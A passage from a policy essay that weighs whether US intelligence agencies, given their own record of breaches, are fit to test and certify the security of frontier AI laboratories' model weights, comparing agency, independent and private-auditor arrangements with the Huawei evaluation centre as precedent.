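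Agencies also attract the strongest attackers. Jeffrey Ladish argued in a 2024 conference talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the most advanced states can break into almost any target if they are willing to pay for it. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and was running Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI. One of his examples was the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers stole many of its designs by breaking into the less secure companies involved in the project and working outwards from there. Brundage's example was the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which succeeded even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect the site. It reportedly cost the attackers about a billion dollars.

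Lists of thefts cannot show how often a good defender loses. *America's Endangered AI* (Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis, 2026) cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and observes that the United States failed to secure its assets in every one. Almost any catalogue of thefts would show the same, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Estimating how well Americans defend themselves would require counting those too, and nobody has that number.

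These points excuse the agencies only in part, because the best-documented thefts did not need a billion-dollar operation. Snowden used ordinary download programs, and Schulte used an administrator session that nobody had closed. An agency that loses its files this way can't say that only a superpower could have taken them, so a breach is some evidence of bad security.

### How far a breach should change an estimate

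Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It needs a starting probability for a belief, and the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true and if it is false. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method and do not describe any real agency.

Suppose someone starts out 70 percent confident that an agency practises good security. They think an agency with good security still has an 80 percent chance of suffering at least one serious breach in ten years that the public hears about. For an agency with bad security, they put the chance at 95 percent. After learning of a breach, their confidence should be:

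(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.56 / 0.845 ≈ 66 percent

The breach has lowered the person's confidence by only four points, because they expected a breach whether the agency's security was good or bad. Evidence has more effect when it is much more likely under one possibility than under the other. Suppose an audit finds no monitoring on the agency's most sensitive network, and the chance of such a finding is 10 percent for an agency with good security and 50 percent for one with bad security. The audit alone would then cut the person's confidence from 70 percent to about 32 percent.

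Each row of the table starts again from 70 percent.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance if security is good | Chance if security is bad | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one known serious breach in ten years | 80% | 95% | 66% |
| At least four known serious breaches in ten years | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| An audit finds no monitoring on the most sensitive network | 10% | 50% | 32% |
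| The same audit finds that the monitoring is in place | 90% | 50% | 81% |

The row for four breaches applies to the NSA, which between 2013 and 2016 had the Snowden leak, the loss of its hacking tools, and the Harold Martin and Nghia Hoang Pho cases. Several breaches count against an agency more than one does, but these four change the estimate less than the single audit finding does. The count would fall to three if Martin or Pho turned out to be the source of the tools.

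People who disagree about the agencies probably disagree most about the 80 percent. Someone who thinks well-run agencies rarely lose secrets might put it at 40 percent, and one breach would then lower their confidence to about 50 percent. No one can settle this with data, because the number of undetected thefts is unknown.

In the example, the breach and the audit are also separate pieces of evidence, but in practice a breach often leads to an audit. The CIA's task force reported the missing monitoring on DevLAN because it was investigating Schulte's theft. Outsiders may learn little from a breach itself but a lot from the investigation that follows, if somebody publishes the findings.

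### Whether a poor defender can be a good judge

An agency with bad security might still be good at judging a laboratory's security, because testing and defending are different skills. Ladish thought that governments had "the best offensive security talent" but not the best defenders. He said that state hackers were much better than the top commercial testers.

He added that states can use illegal methods that commercial testers cannot, such as placing spies in a company or tampering with its suppliers' software. A government team testing an American laboratory with its consent could not do everything a foreign service would either, but its members would know from experience which of these methods work. They could ask the laboratory what would happen if a particular supplier or engineer were working for someone else.

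An agency that fails to protect itself can still be a competent assessor, but breaking its own rules still matters because it may show that those rules are impractical. The NSA's inspector general repeatedly found problems with the agency's rule that two people must be present in data centres and equipment rooms. The rule may be too slow for a busy site, or managers may never have enforced it. A laboratory that failed an assessment for breaking the same rule could fairly ask which explanation is correct.

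If an agency did not enforce a security rule that it applies to laboratories, the value of its assessment depends partly on whether the rule is workable. If the rule is unworkable, laboratories will either fail it or comply only when an assessor visits. If it is workable, the agency may not know what enforcement requires or how to recognise when a laboratory is neglecting it.

At SL-5, the top of RAND's scale, an assessor would also have to apply a standard that most of its own government's secure buildings do not meet. RAND's Sella Nevo said that a hypothetical government project to build advanced AI would probably need more security than most of the sealed facilities where US defence organisations handle highly classified material, as Tschirhart and Stockton reported. The project would need its own servers with no outside connection, and someone would have to check its computers' supply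 chain for hidden back doors. Experience of running a secure government building would therefore not be enough to judge a laboratory at that level.

A poor record of defending itself therefore does not generally disqualify an agency from judging others, although it partly disqualifies it from judging enforcement. The breaches better support the narrower conclusion that no agency should be the only body to hold a laboratory's list of weaknesses or to check the agency's own verdict.

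### What people conclude from the breaches

People who want governments to help secure the laboratories usually cite the breaches. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists the theft of 22 million clearance files among examples of what states can do. Brundage uses the same theft to show that security is hard. Both treat it as evidence of the attackers' strength, not as a reason to keep the government out.

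Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case for the agencies. He grants that the government "does not have a perfect track record" but claims that only the government has the infrastructure and know-how to protect secrets of this importance. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in sealed rooms, strict vetting, and "ongoing intense pen-testing by the NSA or similar", meaning repeated simulated attacks. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made this its top priority.

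His claim is strongest on legal powers. Only a government can threaten to imprison people for leaking secrets, and it can vet staff far more intrusively than a company can. His claim about know-how is harder to accept as stated, because the government's own investigators found that the NSA and the CIA had neglected basic controls. He also does not address the problem that, if the government largely ran the laboratories' security, an NSA red team would be assessing a system its own colleagues had helped to build.

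Ladish would use state hackers to test the laboratories' security but would not put the government in charge of defending them. "They've been hacked too, including the NSA and the FBI," he said of the government. He thought most of the best defenders worked at technology companies, which can pay more and move faster, and that the companies understood AI systems better. He favoured a partnership between government and industry, possibly with some nationalisation, but admitted he had no clear plan for it. His comparison of the talent on each side is an informed opinion, since nobody has measured it.

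Brundage points out that governments have also kept some things safe. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on San Francisco or New York, although many people would like to. He credits very large investments in security, which have protected the weapons while keeping them ready for use. The government has a weaker record of protecting information, since Soviet spies obtained the design of the first atomic bomb.

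He thinks model weights are closer to the weapon than to the design, because they are huge files that few employees need to handle, whereas an employee can pass on an algorithmic idea in a sentence or two. He wants well-funded teams to try repeatedly to break in and confirm that the weights are safe, but does not say who should employ those teams.

Other proposals concern who should make the rules. Heiding and Inglis want binding minimum controls on how frontier laboratories store weights, run training and limit insiders. They want Congress to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so that CISA could set and enforce basic requirements and receive mandatory incident reports. They would also place public officials in the major laboratories. Anne Neuberger also favours requirements, and Brianna Rosen wants the government to give the laboratories specialised security expertise and classified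 threat assessments, according to Gupta.

Several of these people have served in government. Inglis was the NSA's deputy director when Snowden took its documents. Neuberger led intelligence operations at the agency, and Rosen worked on the White House's National Security Council staff. Aschenbrenner, Ladish and Brundage came from AI companies.

So the most explicit call for NSA testing comes from someone who never worked there, while the two NSA veterans asked for rules and support. Inglis and his co-author gave the enforcement role to CISA. These are only a handful of people, and newspapers quoted Neuberger and Rosen briefly, so their silence about NSA verdicts does not show that they oppose them.

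### The view that no laboratory can pass

Another group takes the breaches as evidence that nobody can do what the laboratories have promised. In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), its voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The earlier version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not have the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the change.

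Sceptics who discussed the policy online said they had never believed that a company could keep its weights from state hackers without drastic measures. Some pointed out that states regularly steal classified information, and doubted that a laboratory would be safe even with the controls governments use for top-secret material.

One person objected that the US government already runs Anthropic's models on classified networks, so some version of the weights must be well protected. The reply was that the company must also keep the same weights in internet-connected data centres to serve paying customers. A thief would choose the less secure site. The objection therefore applies only to a model that a company never offers to the public.

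If the sceptics are right, an honest assessor would refuse to certify any laboratory at SL-5 today, and perhaps at SL-4. An assessment would still be useful because RAND's scale has several levels. A laboratory could learn that it would stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service, and a second assessment a year later could show whether it had improved.

The sceptics' view also helps the agencies' case in one respect. Agency staff have seen intruders get into networks that everyone thought were secure, so they may be harder to convince of a laboratory's security than an assessor who has never had a breach.

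### The agency as sole judge

Three arrangements for dividing up the work are the most plausible.

| Arrangement | Who attacks | Who gives the verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency as sole judge | Agency red team | The agency | Nobody outside can check the verdict |
| Agency attacks, independent body decides | Agency red team | A body with no intelligence role | The body may not know what the testers left out |
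| Private auditors with classified help | Cleared private testers | The auditors | The auditors depend on what the agency chooses to share |

The simplest option is to have one agency do everything. The people who know which methods foreign services use would carry out the test attack and decide what the result meant, without having to persuade anyone else that secret evidence was reliable. The agency could also start soon because it already has testers with security clearances.

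The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Jason Ross Arnold (2025) supported in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would move in this direction by having the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook" for protecting highly sensitive AI systems. Arnold, a political scientist, has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he still wants the riskiest models kept in data centres that the government audits. He does not name the auditor, and he would leave low-risk models unregulated. If the NSA wrote the playbook, tested the laboratories against it and then rated them, it would be judging its own standard as well as the laboratories.

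The news site Government Executive reported in August that an agency wants access to "all" AI models. The agency also uses software flaws for spying, so it has its own interest in the verdict on a laboratory's security. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the government's new process for testing models keeps many details confidential. If an agency judged laboratories' security with the same confidentiality, customers could not check its verdict.

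A laboratory that disagreed with the verdict would have nobody to appeal to. The NSA's experience also counts against the arrangement, since it took outside auditors to discover that the agency had reported unfinished reforms as complete.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has already tried dividing up the work of a similar security assessment. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment for British telephone networks, and the government worried that it might be insecure or that China might exploit it. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British staff with security clearances examined Huawei's products and source code. Huawei owned and funded the centre.

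In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's employees were in effect checking Huawei. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with members from other government departments, telephone companies and Huawei. Each year an accounting firm checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

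In its 2018 annual report, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 it reported that the company had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. The centre had also struggled to confirm that the source code it examined was the code running in the networks. An AI laboratory's assessor would face the same difficulty, because a company might show it a well-protected copy of the weights while another copy sat on a different server.

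The 2019 report also said that GCHQ's cyber security centre put the defects down to poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. That judgement was credible partly because it came from people who knew how states interfere with equipment. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion to improve its software engineering.

GCHQ's record did not prevent any of this. The board started work the year after Snowden leaked many of GCHQ's documents. The board's findings did not depend on GCHQ having kept its own secrets, because Huawei's engineers could check the same code for the faults. The published reports described the type and severity of the faults without giving hackers instructions.

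The case does not show that such a body can decide the outcome. In July 2020 the government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The board had given ministers years of evidence about the risk, but new US sanctions that cut Huawei's access to chips prompted the order. Britain could also act on bad findings about Huawei more easily than the United States could act on bad findings about its own leading AI companies, because telephone companies could buy from other suppliers.

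### An agency that attacks and another body that decides

In Britain, the company's own centre did the testing and the intelligence agency chaired the board that judged the results. For AI laboratories, these roles could be reversed, with the agencies doing the testing, because their clearest strength is attack.

An independent body would first agree with the laboratory which systems to test and what access the testers would start with. The agency's red team would then try to reach a harmless file about the size of the model weights. Observers from the body would record how far the testers got, how long they took and whether the laboratory's staff noticed. The body would publish a rating on RAND's scale with the date of the test. The detailed findings would stay at the laboratory so that neither the agency nor the body accumulated them. The body would check the laboratory's repairs and could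 bring the red team back for the hardest ones.

The independent body would need a way to judge the testers too. One method is to plant a few known weaknesses and see whether the red team reports them. Another is to have a private team test the same systems separately and compare the two teams' findings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency's team finds 20 flaws, the private team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The real total would probably be higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other. The comparison would still help, and the body could ask the agency to explain any serious flaw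 that only the private team had reported.

It is not obvious which organisation should judge the laboratories. CAISI already evaluates models and has relationships with the companies, but it cannot compel them to cooperate. CISA could do it under Heiding and Inglis's plan, though it has lost staff and has suffered intrusions itself. A new body would have no breaches on its record, but that would be little evidence of good security, because it would not yet have held any secrets.

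Whoever gave the verdict would have to explain it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept the high-stakes outputs of AI systems entirely on "institutional faith". The same standard would suit security ratings. The independent body could not publish everything, but it could say what the testers tried, what access they started with and whether they reached the file.

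### Private auditors with classified help

A government could also leave private companies to carry out the test attacks and judge the results, and give them some of the agencies' knowledge. Heiding and Inglis want the government to clear some private employees to read classified material when appropriate. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes that intelligence agencies identify foreign attempts to target AI developers and quickly share what they learn through classified and unclassified channels. It cites an Energy Department programme that provides similar help to electricity companies. The article is about helping the laboratories, but auditors could use the same briefings to decide which attacks to imitate.

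The agencies would then share what they knew about foreign hackers without learning the laboratories' weaknesses. Each auditor would learn only its own clients' weaknesses, so a theft from one auditor would not expose every laboratory. The NSA has accepted a version of this arrangement for itself, since a private accounting firm carries out its yearly security audit.

However, the auditors would depend on what the agency chose to share. If it kept its best information back, they would test against an out-of-date picture of the enemy and might not realise it. They would also struggle to defend a bad rating that rested on classified information, because only cleared people at the laboratory could hear the full reasons, and many of its best researchers might not qualify for clearance. Tschirhart and Stockton note that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from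 China. Brundage thinks that requiring clearances for everyone at the leading American companies is not viable, because so many of their essential staff are not citizens.

The laboratories should not choose and pay their auditors directly, for the same reason that GCHQ had a say in who ran Huawei's centre. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from fees pooled across all the laboratories, so that an auditor would not lose the next contract by giving a harsh verdict. This would need a law or an agreement signed by every major laboratory.

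The best arrangement also depends on how good the laboratories' defences are. If OpenAI and Anthropic are still at about SL-3, as the Financial Times' sources said, private auditors could confirm that and check basic repairs, such as extending monitoring to every sensitive cluster, without much secret knowledge. The agencies' testers would matter most once a laboratory claimed to have reached SL-4, because that claim would be about what a foreign intelligence service could do, and an ordinary commercial test would probably not be enough to support it.
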